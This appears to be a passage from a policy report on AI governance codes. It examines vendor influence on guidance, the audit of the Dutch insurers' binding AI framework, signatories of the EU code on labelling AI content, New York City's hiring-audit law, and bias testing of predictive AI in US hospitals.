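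The hiring guidance has the most detailed list of what vendors should disclose, including the product's known limits, how they trained and tested it, and whether they use customers' data to improve it. If vendors' participation simply made guidance weaker, this list should be the least demanding. ISBA's guidance, which no vendor helped write, recommends much less disclosure. It advises advertisers to get access to suppliers' development plans, but it does not tell them to ask for test results.

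This comparison cannot show that vendors made the hiring guidance stronger. Employment law already gives employers strong reasons to ask about bias, and large customers may have demanded this information before FPF wrote the guidance. Vendors lose little by agreeing to disclose information they already have to provide to make a sale.

Rights to inspect a product, or to be compensated when it fails, would cost vendors more, and the advertising and hospital guides include almost none. The hospital guide recommends that hospitals reserve the right to audit how a vendor uses patient data and to penalise violations. To find out whether the product works, however, it recommends only that they request information and ask if the vendor is willing to validate the product on patients like their own. US privacy law already requires contracts with companies that handle patient data, which may explain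 the difference. The Dutch insurers' binding framework also has a rule on purchased systems.

Gray and Rice also limit disclosure, saying that vendors need not reveal trade secrets but should give general information rather than none. Some companies will test for bias under attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. This may encourage a vendor to look for problems it would otherwise avoid finding, but it also gives the vendor a reason not to show customers the results.

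The Advertising Association says that organisations "should" document how they oversee AI content, but that platforms "may consider" safeguards to help small businesses with oversight. We would expect this difference if platforms had softened the text, but it could also be accidental in a voluntary guide, and the association uses equally mild language for advertisers elsewhere.

### When buyers write the demands

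The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José, California, set up in 2023, approaches the problem from the buyer's side. Hundreds of public agencies have since joined, and they share templates for buying AI. One is a fact sheet on which the vendor describes details such as a system's training data, performance and limitations. Another is a standard vendor agreement that agencies can adapt.

Small buyers have more bargaining power when they make the same demands. Suppose it would cost a vendor $50,000 to document its testing properly, and a contract with a small city earns it $10,000. The vendor would rather lose one city than do the work. If ten cities insist on the same document, the vendor can prepare it once and earn $100,000 from the contracts. Honest vendors may also welcome a shared form because it costs them less than answering ten different questionnaires.

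A city that badly wants a product may still accept an incomplete fact sheet or delete a clause from the agreement. Even if the fact sheet is complete, its answers may be false, or the city may have no one who can interpret them. The coalition's templates show what buyers ask for when they write the terms, but not whether residents get better decisions as a result.

A trade association could publish a model contract for its members in the same way. Unlike cities, insurers compete with each other, so agreeing to boycott any vendor that refused the terms would be risky under competition law. But if each insurer remained free to negotiate, smaller ones could still use the model contract to learn what to ask for.

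### Participation and changed content

Most research on corporate influence over AI rules examines who takes part. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, studied the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. More than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. This gave business many opportunities to influence the standards, but a member count can't show how often it succeeded.

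For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, and nine mentioned managing information. Both could happen in a trade association, where the vendor may help choose the topics and then supply most of the facts. But the study covers experts' beliefs about government policy and does not trace changes in particular texts.

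In 2023, *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before. In it, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. A later draft of the AI Act no longer treated such general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. This change, which OpenAI had asked for, moved duties from the maker of a model towards the companies that applied it. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so we cannot tell how much OpenAI's paper mattered. The final Act did impose some duties on makers of general-purpose models.

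To show that a vendor changed an association's code, we would need an early draft, the vendor's comments and the final text, as well as some reason to think that others had not asked for the same change. Associations seldom publish all this.

Vendors' duty to employers looks weaker in the 2026 edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's guidance than in the 2023 edition, though the comparison is rough. Under *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2023), vendors were to give employers access, as far as possible, to the data they needed to test for discrimination, or else run the tests for them. Under the 2026 edition, vendors and employers are to "reasonably cooperate", and in one example a vendor "may also agree" to let the employer test the system before relying on it.

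Other duties became stronger. The first edition had vendors disclose whether they had assessed a product for bias, while the second has them describe their testing procedures and performance measures, tell employers about serious incidents, and build in testing capabilities that support oversight. LinkedIn and Workday contributed to both editions, so their involvement alone cannot explain why some duties became weaker and others stronger.

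### What vendors know that a code needs

Keeping vendors out of the drafting could make a code worse. Gray and Rice give the example of a vendor that trained its résumé-screening software on applications from one industry and never validated it for people with unconventional educations. A logistics company that learns this can have a person check the applications the software flags. On its own, the company could discover the problem only through careful testing, possibly after rejecting good candidates.

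Vendors can also warn about faults that buyers would not think to look for. Generative AI may give different answers to the same question, so an employer that tests it only once on each résumé could miss that a candidate's score changes between runs. The 2026 guidance therefore recommends testing for this variation. A committee that had never built such a system might have required only a single test, which an inconsistent system could pass by luck.

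But an association writing an AI code could ask vendors for technical evidence, publish it, and let others decide who carries each duty. The FSC similarly admits timber companies without giving them control of its forestry rules.

Contributors to the guidance should include people the AI affects, not only vendors and deployers. An insurer and its software supplier may disagree about who should pay for testing, but both save money if a wrongly accused claimant has little chance to appeal. CHAI has patient groups among its members, but the hiring guidance lists no organisation of workers or job applicants among its contributors.

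## What did an audit find when Dutch insurers' AI code was made binding?

The Dutch insurers' AI code makes an insurer responsible for the systems it buys as well as those it builds, and an outside body checks whether members comply. Nearly all participating insurers passed the first audit, in 2023, but 70 percent of the association's members had obtained exemptions by saying that the code did not apply to them. The auditors mainly checked whether insurers had the right procedures, not whether those procedures protected customers.

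### What members must do

The Dutch Association of Insurers (Verbond van Verzekeraars) made its *Ethical framework for data-driven applications by insurers* binding on all members from 1 January 2021. The framework contains 30 standards under seven headings taken from an expert group that advised the European Commission on AI. The standards apply to all modern, data-driven decision-making that affects customers' confidence, so an insurer cannot avoid them by arguing that a simple scoring formula is not AI.

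An insurer that wants to buy fraud-detection software, for example, must first weigh its risks against those of older methods and test whether it makes more errors. If the insurer cannot rule out unjustified discrimination, it must not use the software. Once the software is running, employees must supervise it, and the insurer must monitor its effects on different groups of customers. Customers must always be able to reach a human and get an explanation. Members also promise not to use any technique that conflicts with these principles, even if it is legal.

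These rules cover purchased systems, but none of the 30 standards specifies what an insurer should demand from a vendor. If a vendor refuses to share its test results, the insurer therefore has to do the testing itself or choose another product.

Many of the standards are also open to interpretation. For example, human supervision must be "adequate", and insurers must "strive" to keep as many customers as possible insurable. Each insurer decides for itself what such standards require.

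A customer who thinks an insurer has broken the code can complain to Kifid, the complaints tribunal for Dutch financial services. The Dutch Association of Insurers says it has also set up a disciplinary board, and that both bodies base their decisions partly on its binding codes. The framework calls for an outside audit and for the association to sanction insurers that do not comply, but it does not specify the penalties.

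### How the auditors worked

Stichting toetsing verzekeraars, an independent foundation, has checked compliance with the association's codes on the association's behalf since 2020. It reported the results of the first audit in *Ethisch Kader voor datagedreven toepassingen* (2023).

The foundation turned the framework into 28 points. It discussed a draft with three of the association's committees and then settled the final version itself. It left out two standards that overlap with other association codes, one on following privacy law and one on telling customers how to complain. In October 2022, four months before the audit began, it sent every member the points and an outline of the interviews.

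Each insurer first decided whether any of its systems came under the code. Those that took part sent in documents such as lists of their systems, risk assessments and test results. An auditor then spent a day interviewing people at each insurer, from directors and compliance officers to employees who worked with the systems. For ten of the points, including human supervision and explanations to customers, the auditor looked at only one system, which the foundation chose from the riskier ones after consulting the insurer.

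The auditor tried to agree on each verdict with the insurer's representatives, but had the final say. The foundation found the insurers very open. Employees may reveal problems in a cooperative audit that they would hide from a hostile inspector, but an auditor who relies on what a company provides can easily miss what it leaves out.

An insurer scored 2 on a point if it fully met the requirement, 1 if it met enough of it and 0 if it did not meet it. The foundation classed some points as essential, and an insurer that scored 0 on any of these failed. It then had three months to correct the fault and ask for a second examination. An insurer could therefore pass with a 1 on every essential point and a 0 on all the others.

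### Why most members were not audited

Of the association's 123 members, 86 asked for and received an exemption. The foundation questioned the insurers' reasoning but left the decision mostly to them, since they knew best how their systems worked.

The exempt insurers tended to be small. The 37 insurers that took part held 82 percent of the market, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Verslag Verantwoording Zelfregulering* (2024). Many of the exempt companies specialise in glass, horses or hail damage to crops, for example, and may well have had no system that came under the code. But the exempt companies also include Dutch operations of the large international insurers AIG, Chubb and Zurich.

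The code did not define precisely which systems it covered. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG had written a voluntary toolkit to help insurers apply the code, but the toolkit had no clear thresholds either. The auditors found that one insurer would apply the code to a system while another left out a system that looked similar. They therefore declined to judge how well the sector complied, and called their work a baseline for later audits.

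Nine of the participating insurers also lost a mark because they had not made a complete list of their data-driven systems. If an insurer had left its riskiest system off the list, the auditor might not have known to ask about it.

The pass rate is easy to misread because so many insurers were exempt. The 36 insurers that eventually passed were 97 percent of those audited but only 29 percent of the association's members. The sector's compliance rate could be anywhere between these figures, or even higher, depending on how many of the exempt insurers really had nothing to audit.

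### What the auditors found

Of the 37 insurers, 34 passed the first examination. The three that failed all lacked an adequate system of internal control for their use of AI and the data behind it, and one also failed on other essential points. Two of the three made a total of two corrections and then passed. The third did not ask for a second examination, so the foundation concluded that it did not comply with the code.

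The audit report lists the insurers that took part but does not identify the one that failed, so customers could not know to avoid it. Neither that report nor the association's 2024 account mentions a sanction, so it is unclear whether the insurer faced any consequences for failing.

No insurer got full marks, and 31 had something to improve on at least one essential point. If the foundation had required full marks on the essential points, only six would have passed at first instead of 34.

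The scores varied widely between requirements, as these examples show.

| Requirement | Scored 2 | Scored 1 | Scored 0 | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take suitable security measures | 35 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep systems under human supervision | 34 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Monitor effects on groups of customers | 26 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Do not use systems with unjustified discriminatory bias | 25 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
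| Let customers reach a human and get an explanation | 22 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Train employees who work with the systems | 18 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Improve directors' knowledge of the systems | 8 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Run an education programme for staff who control the systems | 7 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

Of the insurers audited, 25 scored at least one zero. The same number scored a zero on the education programme, so these must be the same companies, and that requirement accounts for 25 of the audit's 64 zeros. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two-thirds of insurers ignored important parts of the code. The framework had three separate standards on training, and the foundation reported that insurers did not understand what each required. Clearer drafting might have prevented many of the zeros.

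The high scores for security may have little to do with the AI code. The foundation pointed out that several of the code's standards on security and privacy overlapped with the association's privacy code, and recommended moving them there. An insurer that already followed the privacy code could have scored well on these standards without changing anything.

A more revealing weakness was that eleven insurers mentioned the right to reach a human in their privacy statements but not when customers applied online. Customers the software has turned down are unlikely to look for help in a privacy statement.

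### How much a good score proves

The foundation acknowledges that it looked mainly at whether controls existed and how insurers had designed them, and only to a limited extent at whether they worked. For example, an insurer got full marks on discrimination if it routinely tested new systems for harm to particular groups and could show that it had done so for one system. The auditor did not have to repeat the test or examine a sample of decisions. The criteria for human supervision covered whether employees had enough information and authority to overrule the software, but not how often they did, so an insurer whose reviewers clicked "confirm" after eight seconds could still get a perfect score.

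Some criteria were also lenient. The framework requires a risk and impact assessment for every data-driven system, but an insurer could score 2 after completing half of its assessments if it had scheduled the rest.

Five points, including the one on discrimination, covered only systems insurers had introduced since 2021. An older fraud model could therefore have missed the discrimination check, although insurers also had to monitor how their existing systems affected groups of customers.

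Most of the systems were simpler than those insurers can buy today. The auditors saw chatbots, software that approved applications or claims automatically, and pricing models that used postcodes or driving behaviour. The standard on self-learning systems did not apply at 33 of the 37 insurers. The foundation described ChatGPT as new and its consequences as hard to predict. The results are therefore weak evidence of how insurers manage generative AI.

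Even a more thorough audit could not have isolated the code's effect. Nobody had measured the same 28 points before the code came into force, and because it bound every member, there was no comparison group. Most insurers relied on existing systems of internal control, some of which they would have had without the code.

The best evidence that the code changed something is that most of the audited insurers had a policy for applying it, which they are unlikely to have written without it. The larger insurers had also created jobs to manage the risks of their technology and set aside time and training for the code. A few insurers had started ethics committees. Together, these findings are good evidence that written policies changed and some evidence that internal procedures did. The audit provides little evidence about daily practice and none about whether fewer honest customers lost money.

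### What the same auditor found under other codes

The foundation's audits of other binding codes suggest that its inspections change how insurers behave. These audits cover more specific rules, such as what an insurer must tell a customer who has fallen behind on premiums.

| Code | Insurers examined | Passed at first | Passed after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI framework | 37 | 92% | 97% |
| Legal assistance | 34 | 21% | 74% |
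| Late payment of premiums | 94 | 10% | 94% |

The legal-assistance code sets out what customers can expect when they ask their insurer for help with a legal dispute. The auditors checked response times, employees' skills and the clarity of letters, among other things. They did not judge whether the legal reasoning in the letters was correct. After the first examination, 27 insurers had to improve and made 50 corrections. A year later, 18 of them passed and nine still had one point to correct. The association sent written warnings to those that had not yet acted.

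For the code on late payments, Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Verslag Verantwoording Zelfregulering* (2026) reports 252 repairs within a year. A common fault was reminder letters that did not explain the consequences of not paying or advise the customer to call about a payment plan.

These audits had no comparison group either. But the insurers made their repairs after an auditor had told them exactly what was wrong, and they had to prove the changes to pass. The audits are therefore the most likely reason so many companies corrected the same kinds of fault within a year. The auditors judged the repairs from documents that insurers uploaded, so the evidence is stronger that insurers rewrote their letters than that employees changed how they treat customers who call.

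The low initial pass rates also suggest that making a code binding achieves little if nobody checks compliance. The late-payment code was binding on every insurer in the audit, yet 90 percent of them failed until the foundation told them what to correct.

The same foundation was therefore willing to fail most of the insurers it examined, which makes it less likely that generally lenient auditors explain the AI framework's high pass rate. More likely, the AI audit was easier to pass. Its new scoring method accepted partial compliance, and many of its standards were too open-ended for an auditor to say that an insurer had clearly broken them.

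### What changed in the revised code

The association revised the framework in 2024, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2025. The association merged some of the standards on training, which left 28 in total. Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Toelichting Ethisch Kader 2025* (2025), a guide for members, explains that the code now covers every AI system under the EU's AI Act. The code also covers other data-driven applications in an insurer's core processes if they affect a person directly or indirectly and also affect customers' trust. It does not cover virus scanners or models for calculating financial reserves.

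The word "indirectly" matters for fraud detection because, according to the guide, the code applies even when an employee reviews the claims that the software flags and makes the final decision. The guide's reasoning is that if the software keeps selecting people from particular groups, the results will be skewed even though a human reviews every case.

Insurers must also keep a register of all their systems that the code covers. An auditor can now compare the registers of two similar companies and ask why only one lists its fraud software. Compiling the register should also help insurers that did not know how many such systems they had.

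The revision does not fully solve the problem of exemptions. Its clearer wording makes an implausible exemption harder to defend, but the insurer still makes the first decision about whether one applies. In July 2025, Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Codewijzer Bindende Zelfregulering 2025* (2025) still told members to determine the framework's exact scope themselves.

### How the code applies to fraud detection

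The guide is more practical than the standards about what can go wrong with fraud software. For example, if half of the claims an insurer investigates come from Amsterdam, it will find a lot of fraud there. Software trained on these results will then select even more people from Amsterdam, and eventually perhaps nobody else. The insurer may think the software is getting better at finding fraud, even though the insurer has mostly stopped checking claims from other places.

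Human reviewers can develop a similar bias. An employee who receives ten highly suspicious files every day may start to assume that every claimant is guilty and treat innocent customers that way. The guide suggests mixing in some randomly chosen claims to remind the reviewer that not every file is suspect. It also warns insurers against accepting a vendor's default settings without question, because the vendor may know nothing about the context in which the insurer will use the product.

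This advice concerns daily practice, which the 2023 audit hardly measured. But the guide is not binding, so an insurer that sends its reviewers only suspicious files does not break the code just by ignoring the advice.

An earlier case shows how a company's usual checks can miss a harmful practice. Dutch insurers share a database of past claims, called CIS. In 2019 it emerged that some insurers had registered people who had never made a claim and had only phoned to ask whether their policy covered something. Employees recorded these calls in the claims system, which copied its records to the shared database every day. Other insurers simply counted how many claims a customer had in the database, which the rules did not allow.

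The insurers' approval procedures had apparently never revealed this fault, because they covered new products and not the processes that several products shared. An auditor who read only the approval documents could have missed it too. To find such a fault, someone would have to trace a telephone call from the customer to the database, or ask customers whether their records were correct.

### The second audit

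The insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars, planned a second audit of the framework for December 2025 to March 2026, but extended the period to June in its January 2026 account. No results seem to be public yet.

The two audits will be hard to compare because the code has a new scope and fewer standards, and the foundation had recommended raising the requirements for each score. A lower pass rate could therefore result from a stricter test, and a higher one from clearer rules. The most useful comparison would follow the same 37 insurers on the points that have not changed. If many of the 86 exempt insurers take part this time, that would suggest they had interpreted the code too narrowly.

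The Dutch central bank, DNB, may provide a separate check. According to its *Toezichtkalender verzekeraars 2026*, DNB planned to ask insurers about their use of AI in its yearly survey and to examine the subject more closely in the second half of 2026. Exempt insurers that told DNB they used AI in pricing or claims would struggle to explain why the code did not apply to them.

Insurers outside the association could in principle serve as a comparison group, but the foundation's audits currently cover only members, so nobody can say whether customers of other insurers are worse off. The association wants the framework to apply to every insurer active in the Dutch market, so that following it does not put members at a competitive disadvantage, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Jaarplan 2026*. In its *Speech* (2026), the AFM, the financial markets regulator, also asked whether foreign insurers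 follow the code.

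## How have AI deployers responded to other codes, guidance and laws?

Deployers outside Dutch insurance have so far been quicker to sign codes than to disclose their use of AI. More than 200 have joined an EU code on labelling AI-generated content since June 2026, but a scan of online advertisements that September found that almost none mentioned AI in their text. In New York City, where the law requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, researchers found audits from fewer than one in twenty employers. American hospitals have a better record. Most that use predictive AI say they test it, though independent and less profitable hospitals do so less often.

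### What the EU's transparency code asks of deployers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required deployers to tell people when they publish a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

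The European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code in June to help firms carry out these duties. Six independent experts wrote it with input from over 180 participants, including associations that represent deployers, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code has one section for vendors, which must make their systems' output detectable by machines, and another for deployers, which must label what they publish.

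Deployers that sign the code promise to put a label with the letters "AI" where people will notice it when they first see the content. Audio needs a spoken notice or another recognisable sound. Signatories also promise to document how they apply the labels, make staff aware of the rules and add missing labels when someone reports them with good evidence. Films, satire and similar works can carry a less intrusive label, for example in the opening credits. Publishers that rely on the exemption for reviewed text must name who is responsible for the text, but they do not have to record each review.

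The code separates measures that the law requires from optional ones, some of which would make the labels more useful. For example, it only encourages deployers to add the word "generated" or "modified", although labels with such wording were clearer and easier to notice in the Commission's own user tests. Signatories must act on reports of missing labels, but the code only encourages them to give the public a way to report them.

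The code allows signatories and their trade associations to agree on good practices for their sector, as long as these are public and consistent with the code. For instance, an advertising association could publish examples of where to put the label in a six-second video.

The Commission's guidelines, which it completed on 20 July, explain what counts as a deepfake. According to Reed Smith (2026), an international law firm, an advertiser may show a real product against an AI-generated background without a label. But if AI makes the product look better than it is, the image is a deepfake. A lifelike portrait of an invented person can be one too. Advertisers can rarely use the lighter rules for creative works, and every advertising example in the guidelines needs a standard label.

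### The advantage of signing

The duty to label applies to every deployer that the Act covers, whether or not it signs the code. Signing makes it easier for a firm to show that it complies. On 8 and 9 July the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate for showing compliance. The Commission says enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code.

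According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), firms that do not sign the code must show that their own measures are good enough. They may have to compare these measures with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information from regulators. Authorities may treat adherence to the code as a reason to reduce a fine. But signing does not prove that a firm has obeyed the law, and a signatory can withdraw by sending a letter.

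The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). In the earlier example of fifty firms, each saved 180,000 euros by skipping a safeguard. Even a 1.2 percent chance of a 15 million euro fine would deter such a firm. But regulators are unlikely to impose the maximum for a few unlabelled advertisements, and Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how national authorities interpret the rules.

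The code adds no duties to those in the Act, so a firm that already intends to obey the law gives up little by signing. This makes the code attractive to careful firms but limits how much it can change behaviour. If signatories start to label their content, they may be doing so only because of the law. The code's own effect would be any additional labelling by firms that would otherwise have misunderstood or ignored the law.

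### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 by 18 November.

| Section signed | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Deployer section only | 163 |
| Vendor section only | 47 |
| Both sections | 56 |
| Total | 266 |

The 219 signatories of the deployer section are a tiny share of the firms that use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about a fifth of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, or hundreds of thousands of firms. Many of them never publish a deepfake and have no reason to sign. The share of relevant firms that signed is therefore higher, but nobody knows by how much.

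The Commission said in July that about half of the signatories were small and recent companies. Its list does not give firms' sizes, but most of the deployers on it are small agencies, consultancies and technology firms, and a few are individuals. A place on an official list is also good advertising for a consultancy that sells advice on AI. The larger deployers include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the jeweller Bulgari and the advertising group Dentsu.

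Marketing and media firms are well represented. Fourteen entries are local offices of two agency networks, McCann and Universal Media, almost all in the Balkans, so there were fewer than 219 independent decisions to sign. About ten more are Greek or Lithuanian news publishers. This clustering suggests that firms sign when their parent company or competitors do. The consumer-goods companies Unilever, Nestlé and L'Oréal, which are among the world's largest advertisers, are not on the list.

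Few signatories come from the other sectors where associations have written AI codes. Only one is recognisably an insurer, the Hungarian company UNION Vienna Insurance Group, and only a handful are recruiters. This is unsurprising because the code covers published content, not decisions about claims or job applicants. Two trade associations have also signed, Embuild for Belgian builders and IVSZ for Hungarian digital companies. Their signatures can set an example for their members but do not commit them to the code.

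### Are advertisers labelling AI content?

Resemble AI, an American company that sells software for detecting AI-generated media, made the first large count since the EU's duties began. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company searched for 509 companies in 26 industries and collected 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram advertisements in September 2026. The software flagged 3,379 files, or 8.9 percent, as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of those files came with advertising text that mentioned AI.

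Resemble AI profits from concern about undetected AI content and has signed both sections of the EU code. Detection software makes mistakes, and if this software wrongly flagged 2 percent of genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 files it flagged would be errors. Removing them would barely change the share of advertisements that mentioned AI.

It is harder to tell how many advertisers broke a rule. The count covered the text around each image or video, so it could have missed labels inside the image or video itself. Meta has been gradually adding its own AI labels to advertisements. About 30 percent of the flagged files that Resemble AI classified by style did not look like real photographs or footage, so many of these probably needed no label. The EU does not require labels on images that advertisers generated before 2 August, and the company could not determine where most of the advertisements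 had run.

The IAB advises embedding a record of AI use in each file, which it hopes platforms will use to flag unlabelled advertisements. For the study, Resemble AI checked 971 files for such metadata and found none. Either the advertisers had not added it, or it had been lost by the time the files reached Meta's public archive. In both cases, a platform could not have used it to flag unlabelled advertisements.

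The overall figure combines the EU code's signatories with other advertisers. Resemble AI's sample includes Lufthansa, which signed the code, and many companies that did not, so the same method could be used to compare the two groups.

Advertisers' opinions before the EU rules began suggest that voluntary labelling would be limited. In a January 2026 survey by the research firm Advertiser Perceptions (2026), 52 percent of advertisers and agencies said that one of the most important times to disclose AI is when the law or a platform requires it. Only 40 percent said the same about AI-generated people or voices, and 17 percent thought advertisers should disclose AI every time.

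New York State has since made disclosure compulsory in some of these cases. Its law on "synthetic performers" took effect on 9 June 2026 and covers AI-generated human characters that are not recognisable as any real person (Protzmann, 2026, *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which is small compared with the cost of a national campaign.

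The IAB cites a 31.5 percent fall in clicks, but other evidence makes it less clear that labels cost advertisers money. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers* describes a test by the research company MediaScience, which showed 900 Americans video advertisements with and without AI labels. None of the four kinds of label significantly changed how much people liked the advertisement, how well they remembered it or which brand they chose. Both results could be right, because people in a test may respond differently from people deciding whether to click.

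Advertisers may still prefer that people don't notice their use of AI. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard analysed over 16 billion showings of display advertisements by 7,000 advertisers. AI-generated advertisements that people took for human work got more clicks than human-made ones or those that looked artificial. The study did not test AI labels, but its findings give firms a reason to avoid them.

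### Newspapers' policies and their articles

News organisations began writing AI policies soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Becker, Simon and Crum compared the policies of 52 organisations around the world in *Policies in Parallel?* and found that transparency and human supervision were common themes.

American newspapers seldom disclose their use of AI in articles. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on about 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers, and it classified roughly 9 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers then read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

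Most of these newspapers were not among those whose policies Becker and her co-authors had studied, so the two studies together do not show that particular publishers broke their promises. Editors may also not have known that a reporter or an outside contributor had used AI. A policy that relies on writers to report their own use will miss those who don't. The EU's duty would not have helped much either, because it exempts text that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for.

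### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 makes disclosure a legal duty, but the authorities rarely check compliance. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have needed an independent auditor to test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools in advance.

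The central measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20 and 15 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. The New York law only requires the employer to publish the figure and lets it keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

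In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law from an applicant's point of view by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3 percent).

Most of the others had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example when the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. An employer can conclude that its managers still make the decisions, and so publish nothing. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether such an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Most Dutch insurers obtained exemptions from their AI code in a similar way, but they had to ask for them.

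Publishing an audit can also be risky, because a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. An employer that publishes nothing attracts little attention. Employers with poor results therefore have the strongest reason to claim that the law does not apply to them, so the published audits probably make hiring software look better than it is.

The published audits also have weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that employers may leave out data from certain periods if they disclose it, and that the rules let auditors decide how to examine the software and interpret the evidence. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino analysed audits conducted under the law and found problems with how reliable the data was and which groups it covered. They work for a company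 that sells audits, so they have an interest in more demanding rules, but they also have practical experience of the current ones.

### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

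The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to a software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received only two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff also made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, which directed only three to the right place.

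Many employers may have broken the law even though few people complained, because applicants seldom know why a company rejected them, and those who never received a notice may not know that software was involved. The Comptroller reported in a summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble finding violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. An employer that published an audit could therefore expect more scrutiny than one that disclosed nothing.

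The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost over half a million dollars.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. These include training staff, writing down enforcement procedures and looking for violations without waiting for complaints. The Comptroller could repeat the review of published audits in a year or two to see whether the department has become better at finding problems.

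The city has been slow to follow similar advice about its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations. It had published preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun to assess the risks of its tools. But some assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies to report which AI systems they used.

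Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, got a better response by inspecting companies directly. In 2024 it reported on audits of firms that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the firms fully or partly accepted all of them. The firms were mostly vendors, and they may not have carried out everything they accepted. Still, they responded to the specific faults the regulator identified, whereas New York's employers could remain silent.

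### Which hospitals test their AI

Hospitals have a practical reason to test AI on their own patients. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program performed substantially worse than its vendor had reported. It missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

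In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 national survey. About 65 percent used predictive models, for example to identify patients who might deteriorate. Of these hospitals, 61 percent said they had tested the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44 percent said they had tested them for bias.

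Hospitals were more likely to test their predictive models if they developed their own, belonged to a larger health system or had high profit margins. This suggests that money and expertise matter as much as willingness. Building a model requires data scientists, who can also test one. A small independent hospital that buys its model may have nobody who can test it, yet may need the test more if its patients differ from those in the vendor's data. Among hospitals with predictive models, 79 percent got some from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

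Later figures are higher. The US health department's technology office reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82 percent said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74 percent for bias, while 79 percent monitored it after introducing it. Part of the increase may come from differences in how the two analyses counted hospitals that had tested only some of their models.

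The guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI cannot explain these figures, because it appeared in 2025. Federal law is a more plausible influence. In 2024 the government adopted a rule that required hospitals receiving federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients. This requirement applied from May 2025, so some hospitals may have started testing before then. They may also have responded to publicity about failures such as that of the sepsis program.

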